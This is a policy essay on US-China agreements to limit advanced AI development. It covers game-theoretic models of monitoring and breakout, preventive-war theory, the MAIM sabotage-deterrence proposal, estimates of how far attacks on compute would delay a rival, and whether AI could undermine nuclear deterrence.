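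Monitoring that is enough to deter cheating would still often fail to stop it. At the minimum level needed for deterrence, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success. Even with the most monitoring both countries would accept on the first day, that chance would be 51%. Limiting it to 10% would take more than three times as much monitoring as they would accept. The agreement therefore relies on each government having judged the other's motives correctly. If Beijing or Washington valued a breakout at 4 instead of 3.2, the minimum level of monitoring wouldn't deter it.

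Even with good enough monitoring, the two countries still need to trust each other. If each expects the other to cheat, racing is still the best choice for both, as in a trust dilemma. Gan also assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm. In practice, a false alarm could lead one country to resume racing, which would give the other good reason to do the same.

The follower may not even gain much by catching up. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but then it has nobody to copy and its own research is slow. The leader restarts after three years and is still the first to build AI that outperforms top human experts in every field, in month 39.6. The payoff of 3.2 therefore makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it to attack.

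A breakout by the leader, in this case the United States, could be more dangerous. Gan assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to respond. If growing compute also shortened this window, and 12 months of full-speed progress were enough for a decisive advantage, the agreement would last only until month 12.4.

### When the rivals are evenly matched

In this model, an agreement is harder to keep when both sides have equal compute. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it from breaking the agreement would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the countries would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, they could at least start the agreement.

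If the two countries have equally capable AI as well, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once. How long the agreement lasts then depends on how long a lead the cheater needs. If six months of full-speed progress is decisive, the countries can't afford enough monitoring even on the first day. If it takes nine months, the agreement lasts until month 5.7, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8. China's progress on chips would therefore make a deal harder to keep, and so would Plan A's policy of letting others catch up with the leaders.

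A larger American lead would also give China less reason to keep the agreement. Gan assumes that a pause preserves each country's share of strategic control, so China might reasonably question why it should make sacrifices to stay in second place. If the leader could expect 55% of that control instead of half, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating and more from a successful breakout, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8.

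### Open withdrawal and empty threats

In this game, a country loses by openly leaving the agreement, because its rival restarts development immediately. The country then gets the race payoff of 1.0 instead of an agreement worth 1.64 on the first day. This holds only while the government believes that a race is dangerous. Suppose a new president decides that a race is no more likely to cause a catastrophe than a pause, which carries a 10% chance. Cooperation is then worth only 0.6 more than a race, because pausing is cheaper than developing AI. That is less than the 0.86 that monitoring costs, so the president would withdraw even if the other side had kept every promise.

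A race can also be so dangerous that the threat to restart it doesn't deter cheating. With the 80% chance of catastrophe from Gan's simulation, a leader that discovered a breakout in the first months would rather let the follower go ahead than join a race that would probably destroy them both. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. A country that discovered a breakout in the first 6.1 months would have to give in or find another way to stop the cheater, such as attacking its data centres.

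## The pressure to strike first

A country could attack a violator's AI programme with malware, sabotage by an agent, or missiles. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A Chinese attack on data centres in the United States, or a US attack on data centres in China, would be much more dangerous because both countries have nuclear weapons.

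A country that expects a rival to overtake it might also attack to prevent that, even if nobody has broken an agreement. This would be a preventive attack, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to one that seems imminent.

### Why a state might attack before it is overtaken

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree about who would probably win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that one reason they sometimes fight anyway is the commitment problem, in which a settlement depends on a promise that one side will later have good reason to break.

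Suppose the United States and China are dividing influence, trade and other benefits worth 100 in total. Today each has an even chance of winning a war, which would destroy 20 and leave 80 for the winner. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40. Now suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence, which would raise its chance of winning to 90%. It could then expect 72 from a war and would accept no less in peace, which would leave China with 28 at most. China can still expect 40 from fighting now, so it attacks.

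The United States would promise to take only 55 and leave China 45, which would be better for both than a war today. But nobody could enforce that promise once the United States was stronger. The table shows how the result depends on the size of the shift.

| US chance of winning after the shift | Least the US would accept | Most China could keep | China's expected gain from war now |
|---|---|---|---|
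| 60% | 48 | 52 | 40 |
| 75% | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 90% | 72 | 28 | 40 |

Robert Powell worked out the general condition in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). If Δ is the shift in the chance of winning and d is the share of the benefits that war destroys, a declining state that cares about the long run will attack when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

With d = 0.2, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points. It also has to be fast, because Δ is the change between one round of bargaining and the next. If the same 40-point shift came four points at a time, the two governments could adjust the division at each step without fighting. A slow rise in American AI capabilities would therefore be less dangerous than a sudden one, even if both ended at the same level.

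Neither government in this example is aggressive or mistaken about the other. Fearon points out that the declining state may attack even if it doesn't fear an invasion, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. German leaders had a similar fear of Russia's growing army in 1914. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody would have believed it would keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, but he thinks it made Germany much more willing to risk war.

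The same arithmetic seems to rule out preventive war between nuclear powers. If a war destroyed 40 of the 100, China, with an even chance of winning, could expect only 30 from fighting now. Even if the United States later became certain to win, it could get only 60 from a war, so China could keep up to 40 in peace. When the two sides start with even chances, attacking is never better than waiting if war destroys more than a third of the benefits.

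But this assumes that a later war would be just as destructive as one today. If superintelligence let the United States win with almost no losses, it could demand everything, and even 30 would look good to China. Oscar Delaney, in his IAPS review of the argument for AI deterrence, calls this an "overwhelming strategic advantage". A state with a merely decisive advantage would also win, but might suffer heavy losses. China's reason to attack early therefore depends on how heavy it thinks US losses would be in a later war, and that depends largely on whether China's nuclear weapons would still work as a deterrent.

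Fearon suggests that a rising state can avoid an attack by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. A US-China agreement to limit AI would restrict one such source for both countries. A breakout would bring back the sudden shift in power, and the country that discovered it might have only a few months to decide whether to attack.

### Secrecy and the fear of a surprise attack

Governments may also fight because they disagree about who is stronger. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. Japan might have won concessions by proving its strength. But Russia had no reason to take Japan's word for it, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

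*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies both of Fearon's explanations to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war, mostly because of the commitment problem. AI laboratories also face a difficulty similar to Japan's. A laboratory could most convincingly show a rival how advanced its secret model is by letting the rival examine it, but that could reveal how to copy the model or defend against it.

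A large advantage from attacking first can make a peaceful bargain impossible. Suppose that war again destroys 20 of the 100 and that whichever country attacks first has a 70% chance of winning. Each can expect 56 from attacking first (70% of the remaining 80), so each would need at least 56 to keep the peace. Together they would need 112, so no division of the 100 can satisfy both. If attacking first gave only a 55% chance of winning, each would need 44 and many divisions would work.

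Fearon thinks advantages this large are rare. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about the value of attacking first, they didn't reason that one side would attack whatever the diplomats agreed. After all, they had lived at peace with the same weapons before the crisis. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle. In the AI race, one side's preventive motive could easily give the other a pre-emptive one. If Beijing thinks the United States is about to bomb its data centres to stop a breakout, it has a reason to strike the American forces that would carry out the attack.

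### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of such attacks to keep the peace. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is the one Arnold criticised because AI progress is so hard to observe.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would spy on each other's AI projects. If a project looked like a bid for dominance, rivals could sabotage it secretly, then attack it openly with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that this threat already exists, because data centres are expensive, exposed and slow to replace, which makes AI projects easier to attack than to defend. They think the threat could be stabilising, because if no country can expect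 to reach superintelligence alone, none gains much by rushing, and each has to develop AI at a pace its rivals will tolerate. That would leave more time for safety research and make it harder for a single country to dominate the others.

For this to work, governments must see enough of each other's projects to recognise a dangerous one, and be able to sabotage it. They must also make clear which actions would provoke which responses, so that a cyberattack doesn't escalate into war by mistake. The proposal calls for advance planning and for data centres to be built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

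MAIM is less like mutual assured destruction than its name suggests. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to attack a country that has only trained a model. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, objects to basing stability on such threats. He wants the great powers to rely instead on mutual restraint, assurances to each other and resilience to attack.

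### The objections and the replies

Critics say it is unclear what should trigger an attack. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a country could approach superintelligence gradually, using slightly more chips and slightly larger training runs each month, without any single step seeming worth a war. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (AI Frontiers) that the most plausible route to dominance is fully automated AI research, which they call intelligence recursion.

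That threshold is clear in theory, but a laboratory could automate tasks one at a time, and spies might not learn when the last researcher had stopped contributing.

Delaney argues that an unclear threshold can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but it would probably be more aggressive if it knew there would be no response. A state could also show where its limits are by starting with small acts of sabotage and leaving time to negotiate. This gradual approach works best if AI progress is slow. If a breakout takes four months, several rounds of sabotage and talks might use up the whole response window.

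Fear of retaliation is a more basic problem. An American data centre may serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces as well as AI researchers, so the United States might take an attack on it as an attack on the whole country. If its leaders had publicly promised to retaliate, they would find it hard to back down. Defenders of MAIM answer that China wouldn't begin with missiles. Cyberattacks are already common between rival states, and covert sabotage is harder to trace. But milder attacks are easier to survive, and a country that believed it was close to superintelligence might accept the damage and continue.

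Washington might also doubt that Beijing meant its threats. China has issued many "final warnings" that led to nothing, and bombing another country's civilian AI projects is far outside what governments normally consider. But Delaney notes that opinions about strategy can change quickly, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

China may not want to attack. Many influential people there doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. China might also expect to copy American advances fast enough to avoid falling far behind. In that case, it would prefer that American laboratories keep working, because their discoveries would help China too.

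The case for expecting attacks rests mainly on distrust. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, for example. This is Fearon's commitment problem again. Delaney considers whether the United States could make such a promise believable by designing its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block anyone who tried to build an AI without that rule. He suspects that the United States wouldn't want to limit itself so much. China would also need some way to check that the model contained the rule.

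### How likely is MAIM to work?

Delaney divides the argument for MAIM into three claims and estimates how likely each is. For simplicity he assumes that the United States leads and China tries to stop it.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone builds superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China attacks and delays US AI development by at least six months | about 60% |
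| If so, the US backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these gives a chance of about 25% that threats or attacks would stop the United States from building superintelligence alone. The same estimates imply a chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China would attack and the United States would not back down. So for every three cases in which MAIM slows AI as intended, there would be two in which nuclear powers are in a serious conflict and neither has agreed to stop.

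These are one person's guesses, and they affect each other. China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back, and the United States may not race openly if it expects an attack. Delaney also thinks the United States would be more willing to back down if China slowed its AI development too. China would have trouble demanding that American laboratories stop while its own kept going.

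Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared a world governed by threats of sabotage with three alternatives. They rate the risk of war in that world as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. They rate both risks as low under an internationally agreed halt, which they favour. They doubt that a system of sabotage threats would stay stable, because it requires governments to be able to see and disrupt each other's projects. Governments can probably do both while training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they may not be able to if AI needs less hardware.

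They also point out that laboratories would have to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists, but open enough for foreign governments to spy on and sabotage. It is hard to imagine the United States deliberately leaving its most valuable laboratories that vulnerable.

### RAND on preventive attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND examine three scenarios for war over AGI. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same two findings.

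The difference makes sense because a country that already has AGI knows what it can do and may be able to use it in the attack, while a country that only fears a rival's AGI has to start a war based on a forecast, against an opponent that may be stronger. If this is right, a breakout could lead either side to attack. A successful violator might strike the other country's data centres to keep it from catching up, which would turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

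In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller writes that leaders' expectations of AGI will affect stability more than how fast it actually arrives. A government might attack if it wrongly thought its rival was months from superintelligence, but not if it underestimated the rival's progress. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants favoured a more aggressive American response if they thought the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage. The government would have had to bypass its usual procedures to act quickly enough.

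This creates a dilemma for anyone who advises governments on AI. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) asks whether to explain to policymakers how powerful AI may become, or mostly avoid the subject and hope that AI brings stability when it arrives. Leaders who don't take superintelligence seriously have little reason to start a war over it, but they also have little reason to sign an agreement. Much the same beliefs that would bring China and the United States to the negotiating table could also lead one to attack the other.

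Two of Mueller's fellow contributors disagree about whether speed is dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed makes the race dangerous because companies and governments neglect safety to keep up. By Kreps's reasoning, a pause without good inspection could be bad because it would prolong the uncertainty. But a pause with good inspection could give both sides the information she thinks stability requires, without the haste that worries Brundage.

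Mueller sorts the ways to discourage a preventive attack into three groups: making it less likely to succeed, threatening to retaliate, and offering the rival something better than attacking. Defenders have to protect many targets, and an attacker needs only one that is badly defended. Threats work poorly against untraceable sabotage. Offers might include openness about AI projects or shared technology, which an arms-control agreement could also provide.

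### How much time an attack would buy

Most of this debate assumes sabotage would work. A quantitative model published in July 2026 tests this by estimating how long attacks on compute would delay superintelligence in China or the United States. It starts from a forecast of each country's compute, in which China's share of the world total falls from about 14% to 9% by the time of the attack. It measures progress by effective compute, which includes better algorithms as well as more chips. The model then removes some chips and recalculates when the country would reach superintelligence. Losing chips also slows the discovery of better algorithms, because researchers need compute for experiments.

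| What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|
| 50–90% of compute, in the largest data centres | Very little delay |
| Chip factories | A peak delay almost ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Data centres and chip factories | Not much more delay at best, but effective for longer |
| Data centres and factories, then 90% of new compute every month | A much longer delay |

In these scenarios, attacks in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by at most three years. The modeler suggests a rough range of one to five years for the delay from attacks in general.

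A single attack on data centres achieves little because countries keep installing new chips. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and doubles its stock every year. An attack destroys 90, but factories keep supplying new chips as planned. A year later the country has 110 units, more than before the attack, though it would otherwise have had 200. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, the attack cuts it to 32% of what it would otherwise have been, but it recovers to 74% after one year and 88% after two.

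The defender can also make better use of the compute that survives. In the model, the government can give 90% of it to the leading company, which uses all of that share for research. After an attack on both data centres and factories, this makes up for nearly all the damage.

An attack on a country's compute can leave its leading research project with slightly more compute than before if most of what survives goes to that project. Suppose the leading company has a quarter of the country's compute and uses 37% of that to serve customers, the share the model assumes at first. Its researchers then have about 16% of the national total. If an attack destroys 80% of all compute and the company's researchers receive 90% of the rest, they have 18% of the original total, although the country has lost most of its AI services. In the model, an attack on the supply of chips alone can backfire in the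 same way. If China blockaded Taiwan, for example, the American government might respond by concentrating its chips in a single project that moved faster than any company would have.

An attack on chip factories is most effective early, before the rival has installed the chips it needs. But that is also when governments know least about whether superintelligence is coming, and few leaders would start a war over a disputed forecast. By the time powerful models provide better evidence, most of the necessary chips are already in data centres, and bombing the factories achieves little.

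Delaying a rival's AI development even modestly would require attacks on several dozen sites. The author considers this enormously difficult for the United States and almost infeasible for China, which would have more sites to hit and is less able to project military power across an ocean. China would also hurt itself by destroying the factories that make the chips it imports or smuggles, and an American counter-attack could leave it further behind.

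The real delays might be longer. The model assumes that the defending country keeps building data centres as planned, but investors and insurers might refuse to back buildings that a rival had just shown it would bomb. Algorithms might also improve more slowly than in the model, so lost chips would matter for longer. The model includes only damage to compute, and a campaign of cyberattacks and sabotage might also slow research directly. On the other hand, a country under attack would probably spend more on AI, move its projects into protected facilities and put the armed forces in charge.

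If the United States were six months ahead and China could delay it by two years without retaliation, China would take an 18-month lead. That prospect makes an attack more tempting, but it also makes retaliation nearly certain, because the United States would have strong reason to slow China by at least as much.

The result also weakens the case for preventive war. In Fearon's and Powell's models, a war settles the dispute permanently, and China gets 40 on average because it has an even chance of winning everything. An attack on data centres would only postpone the shift in power. A few years later, China would face the same decision again, against an angrier opponent with better-protected projects. The attack is worth its risks only if China can use the delay, for example to catch up or to negotiate an agreement.

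### Would the threat of attack hold a deal together?

An agreement would remove some of MAIM's weaknesses. A ban on training runs above a certain size would set a clear threshold, and inspectors could provide better evidence than spies that a country had crossed it. Delaney thinks verification is crucial to whether a system of mutual threats lasts for years, because a country that can't tell whether its rival is complying will be tempted to break out first. Barnett and Scher ask how such a system might develop into a verified agreement.

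Attacks would do more lasting damage if the agreement had limited the supply of chips. Suppose a country that had stopped making AI chips broke out openly, and its rival destroyed 90% of its compute. Research would run at 32% of its normal speed, so a year's work would take just over three years unless the country built more chips. This would lengthen the response window after an open breakout.

The threat is much less useful against a covert project. A government can't bomb a data centre it hasn't found, and even if it finds one, it may not know whether there are others. It could attack the declared sites as punishment, but that would destroy the legal research and leave only the hidden project running.

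Fear of attack also gives both countries a reason to hide and disperse their chips, even if neither plans to cheat. A register of data centres is also a list of targets, so Chinese leaders might want to keep a reserve of chips inside a mountain in case of attack. To the Americans, the reserve would look like preparation for a covert breakout, and China might later use it for one.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient to attack. A rival that expects an attack to fail has less reason to try it, so this could reduce the risk of war with or without an agreement. But a country that could survive an attack would also have less to fear from breaking the agreement. An agreement enforced by the threat of attack needs data centres to stay vulnerable, and a government that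 distrusts its rival will not want to leave its own data centres exposed.

The threat of attack is also weakest against the United States, where the agreement most needs a deterrent. China would probably lose a renewed race, so it already has little with which to deter an American breakout, and the July model suggests that it would also struggle to destroy enough American compute. It might threaten sabotage or a wider war instead. The United States could attack China more effectively, but China already has more reason to keep the agreement because it would lose more if the agreement collapsed.

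Using attacks to enforce an agreement would also make mistakes more dangerous. A false alarm could start a war, whereas it would only end the agreement if the penalty for cheating were a return to the race. A country that knew it was innocent but expected its rival to attack anyway would have a reason to strike first.

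## Whether nuclear deterrence survives, and what follows for a deal

A country that won the AI race could dominate a nuclear-armed rival only if the rival could no longer retaliate. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the winner will not "rule the world" if advanced AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact. But if AI breaks deterrence, they argue, the loser could end up defenceless, so it has a reason to take enormous risks before that happens.

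Even with a working deterrent, the loser of an AI race would be much weaker than before. The United States couldn't credibly threaten Russia with nuclear war over Ukraine, because Americans didn't care enough about the outcome to risk their own cities. Goldstein and Salib expect the same limit to apply after the race. If the United States lost, it could probably still deter an invasion of its own territory, but not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The winner could fight proxy wars almost freely, as long as it didn't invade countries whose nuclear weapons still worked.

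### Two unequal arsenals

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 nuclear warheads, and *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, by the same group, puts the American stockpile at about 3,700. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China is building three large fields of missile silos and more missile submarines, and it also has missiles on trucks.

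Most of China's warheads are not ready to fire. Kristensen and colleagues think China stores nearly all of them away from its missiles, so soldiers would have to move them and mount them on the missiles before launch. President Xi Jinping has also purged leaders of the force that operates the land-based missiles, which makes him less likely to give it warheads in peacetime.

No treaty limits either arsenal. New START, which never covered China, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes this partly to the war in Ukraine and partly to American worries about China's build-up. The Trump administration promised a "new era" of nuclear arms control, but by September it had not engaged constructively with China or Russia, according to Kimball (2026) in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. The United States is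 also working on Golden Dome, a large expansion of its missile defences that President Trump announced in January 2025.

### Finding the weapons

An attacker could try to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, block the order to fire them, or shoot down the missiles after launch. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that they think AI could help with all three, but that the defender usually has a cheaper countermeasure.

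*Submarines* are the hardest to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects a country with a large AI lead could afford to do this on a huge scale. It would use radar satellites to spot wakes on the surface, satellite lasers to detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow them.

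The other side could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarine noise through underwater loudspeakers. AI would also help it hide. The RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks AI could act as a "fog of war machine" that makes military deception more effective, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes a scenario in which large numbers of underwater drones imitate a missile submarine.

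The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press write in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) that the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War. Those submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think American submarines were vulnerable. Both claims could be true, because American submarines have direct access to two oceans, while China's have to pass between islands, some of which belong to American allies.

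*Mobile missiles* rely on moving between hiding places. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and radio signals than its analysts can study, and AI could search them for launchers. The AI wouldn't have to find a launcher's exact position, because an attacker could fire several nuclear warheads into a small area. But the defender can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers or drive the real ones faster. In a crisis, it could also attack the satellites. Most of these measures need no advanced AI, so a country that has fallen behind could still use them.

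Silos don't move, so they depend on being hard to destroy. Lieber and Press calculate that in 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying one, and that better guidance had raised this to about 90% by 2017. A country can still launch its silo missiles before the attack arrives, but China could not do this with missiles whose warheads are in storage. Even a country with its missiles ready might have little time. Pimpale notes that a missile fired from a submarine on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

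Greater accuracy might also weaken the moral objection to a first strike. Pimpale argues that very accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which would cause little or no fallout and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. He thinks governments would find that death toll easier to accept.

### Missile defence

To stop a large attack, a defender must detect hundreds of missiles flying at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads, all in less than half an hour. Winter-Levy said the United States might spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that could perhaps block North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

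Pimpale thinks AI could make missile defence affordable. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to build more missiles than the defender can stop. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage.

That would take a hundredfold fall in cost, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s. The interceptor would then cost as much as the missile, which could still carry cheap decoys. Even a tenfold fall looks optimistic. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend roughly half to two-thirds of their money on research, development and administration. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to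 remove most of the cost of production, including materials and technicians' work. Pimpale argues that parts would get cheaper too, because much of their price covers design and testing, and that military equipment involves even more paperwork than commercial rockets.

Missile defence is much more useful to a country that has struck first, because it only has to stop the missiles that survived the strike. But the victim could retaliate without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo with a supposed range of thousands of miles, and a country could smuggle a bomb into a port.

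### Attacks on the chain of command

An attacker that blocked the order to retaliate would not have to destroy every nuclear weapon its rival has. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to disrupt a rival's command networks, though he is very unsure how well they would work. Even a delay of a few hours could give the attacker more time to hunt for submarines and launchers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that autonomous weapons might destroy command posts unusually fast (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025).

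Nuclear powers have prepared for the loss of their leaders. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation even if its leaders were dead.

An attacker also couldn't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and the victim might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack.

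If these precautions seemed inadequate, Goldstein and Salib expect governments to try more extreme ones. Governments might authorise more officers to launch, or let machines launch automatically, despite American and Chinese pledges to keep humans in control. A weak state could even threaten to blow up a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. All these measures would make an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion more likely.

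### How many of 600 warheads would survive?

Suppose a country has 600 warheads, roughly as many as China, and each is a separate target. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, and the attempts are independent, six survive on average. The chance that all 600 are destroyed is 0.99^600, or 0.24%.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
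|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 6 | 0.24% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99.99% | 0.06 | 94% |

Going from 99% to 99.9% makes an enormous difference, and an attacker might manage it without better weapons. If one shot has a 90% chance of destroying a silo, two independent shots have a 99% chance and three have a 99.9% chance. Firing three shots at each of 600 targets would take 1,800 warheads, less than half of the American stockpile. A missile defence that stopped 90% of the surviving missiles would have the same effect as the third shot. But extra shots don't help against a submarine the attacker hasn't found.

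In practice, several warheads are often stored in one place and can be destroyed together. If the 600 were in 50 places, with 12 in each, a 99% chance of destroying each place would give about a 60% chance of destroying all of them. The average number of survivors would still be six, but there would be about a 40% chance that 12 or more survived. China usually stores its warheads away from their missiles, which may therefore make a surprise attack easier if the attacker knows where the stores are.

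A shared failure can matter even more. Suppose the attacker still destroys each warhead with 99% probability, but a cyberattack also has a 20% chance of cutting every command link, so that no surviving warhead can be fired. The average number of usable survivors falls only from 6 to 4.8, but the chance of no retaliation rises from 0.24% to about 20%.

The attacker can suffer a shared failure too. It may believe it has a 99.9% chance of destroying each warhead and expect an average of 0.6 to survive. But if there is a 10% chance that decoys have fooled its whole tracking system, allowing half of the warheads to survive, the average rises to about 30. No government could test for this failure by rehearsing the attack.

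Tan's paper on the AI race includes a formula for when a first strike pays. If π is the chance of disarming the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of attacking, Tan finds that the prize has to be worth at least

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If we ignore I, a strike with a 0.24% chance of success makes sense only if the prize is worth about 415 times the damage from retaliation (D). The prize has to be worth four times D if the chance is 20%, and about 0.8 times D if it is 55%. If D is the loss of one's country, even the 0.8 threshold should deter almost anyone.

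But D depends on how many warheads get through. Most academic specialists think a few would be so devastating that the exact number hardly matters. American policy has long been to limit the damage by destroying as many enemy weapons as possible, on the reasoning that losing two cities is much better than losing 20. Under that policy, AI could make a first strike more tempting without making it perfect.

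### Could the defender keep up?

Countermeasures work only if the defender has time to adopt them. New equipment can take a decade or more to build, though decoys and netting are much quicker to make. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first American Columbia-class submarine, whose formal construction began in 2020 and should end in 2031. If AI produced ten years of progress in sensors in one year, a rival might learn to find the submarine before it went to sea.

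The attacker would also need time to launch satellites, build interceptors and train its forces, and the other side would see much of this happening. The most worrying advance would be software that found submarines or launchers in data the United States already collects, since China might not notice that anything had changed. Winter-Levy uses the term "window of vulnerability" for the period before the defender catches up.

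In his essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon doubts that AGI will end mutual nuclear vulnerability. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that he thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent attacker. That seems likely if progress is gradual, but past experience with submarines and missiles would be a poor guide if a century of progress came in a few years.

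### Would anyone believe a nuclear threat over AI?

A state that feared losing its deterrent might threaten to use it while it still worked. Oscar Delaney's list of possible attacks on AI projects, published by IAPS, ranges from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes. China could use small nuclear weapons on data centres, or explode a few high above the United States to wreck electronics across the country, which might set AI development back by years. Delaney considers these much less likely than the milder attacks.

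A Chinese threat to use nuclear weapons to stop a training run is hard to believe because the United States could retaliate from a stockpile six times as large. China would be accepting probable destruction now to avoid possible domination later. It would also break its long-standing promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

Threats can fail even when a country's nuclear forces are at stake. Russia had warned that a conventional attack on its strategic weapons could provoke a nuclear response. Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with cheap drones anyway in June 2025, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons (Rose Gottemoeller, *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, Foreign Affairs). An American data centre is a less obvious reason for nuclear war than a Russian bomber base. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, so it had more reason to ignore a warning than Washington would.

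China could more credibly threaten to do something that might lead to nuclear war, such as sabotaging data centres while its nuclear forces were on alert. Suppose China rates nuclear war as a loss of 100 and American domination as a loss of 50, and sees a 40% chance of domination if it does nothing. Its expected loss from waiting is 20, so it would accept up to a 20% chance of nuclear war to remove the danger of domination. If it saw only a 5% chance of domination, it would accept at most a 2.5% chance of war.

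China would find it difficult to time a threat. If it made one years before superintelligence, the danger would still be speculative and Washington would probably think Beijing was bluffing. By the time the danger is obvious, the United States may already be able to find China's submarines. A threat would be most convincing in between, when a breakout looks likely and China's deterrent still works. If a breakout takes only a few months, China might not recognise that moment until it has passed.

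An agreement would help by defining clear violations, such as expelling inspectors. But if China had threatened a nuclear response to that violation, a dispute over inspectors' visas could turn into a nuclear crisis.

### If both governments trust their deterrents

An AI agreement has the best chance if both governments are confident that their nuclear weapons will keep working. A covert project might bring its owner wealth and better conventional forces, but it couldn't force a nuclear-armed rival to surrender. Inspectors could miss some chips without putting either country's survival at risk, and the two governments would have time to negotiate after a violation.

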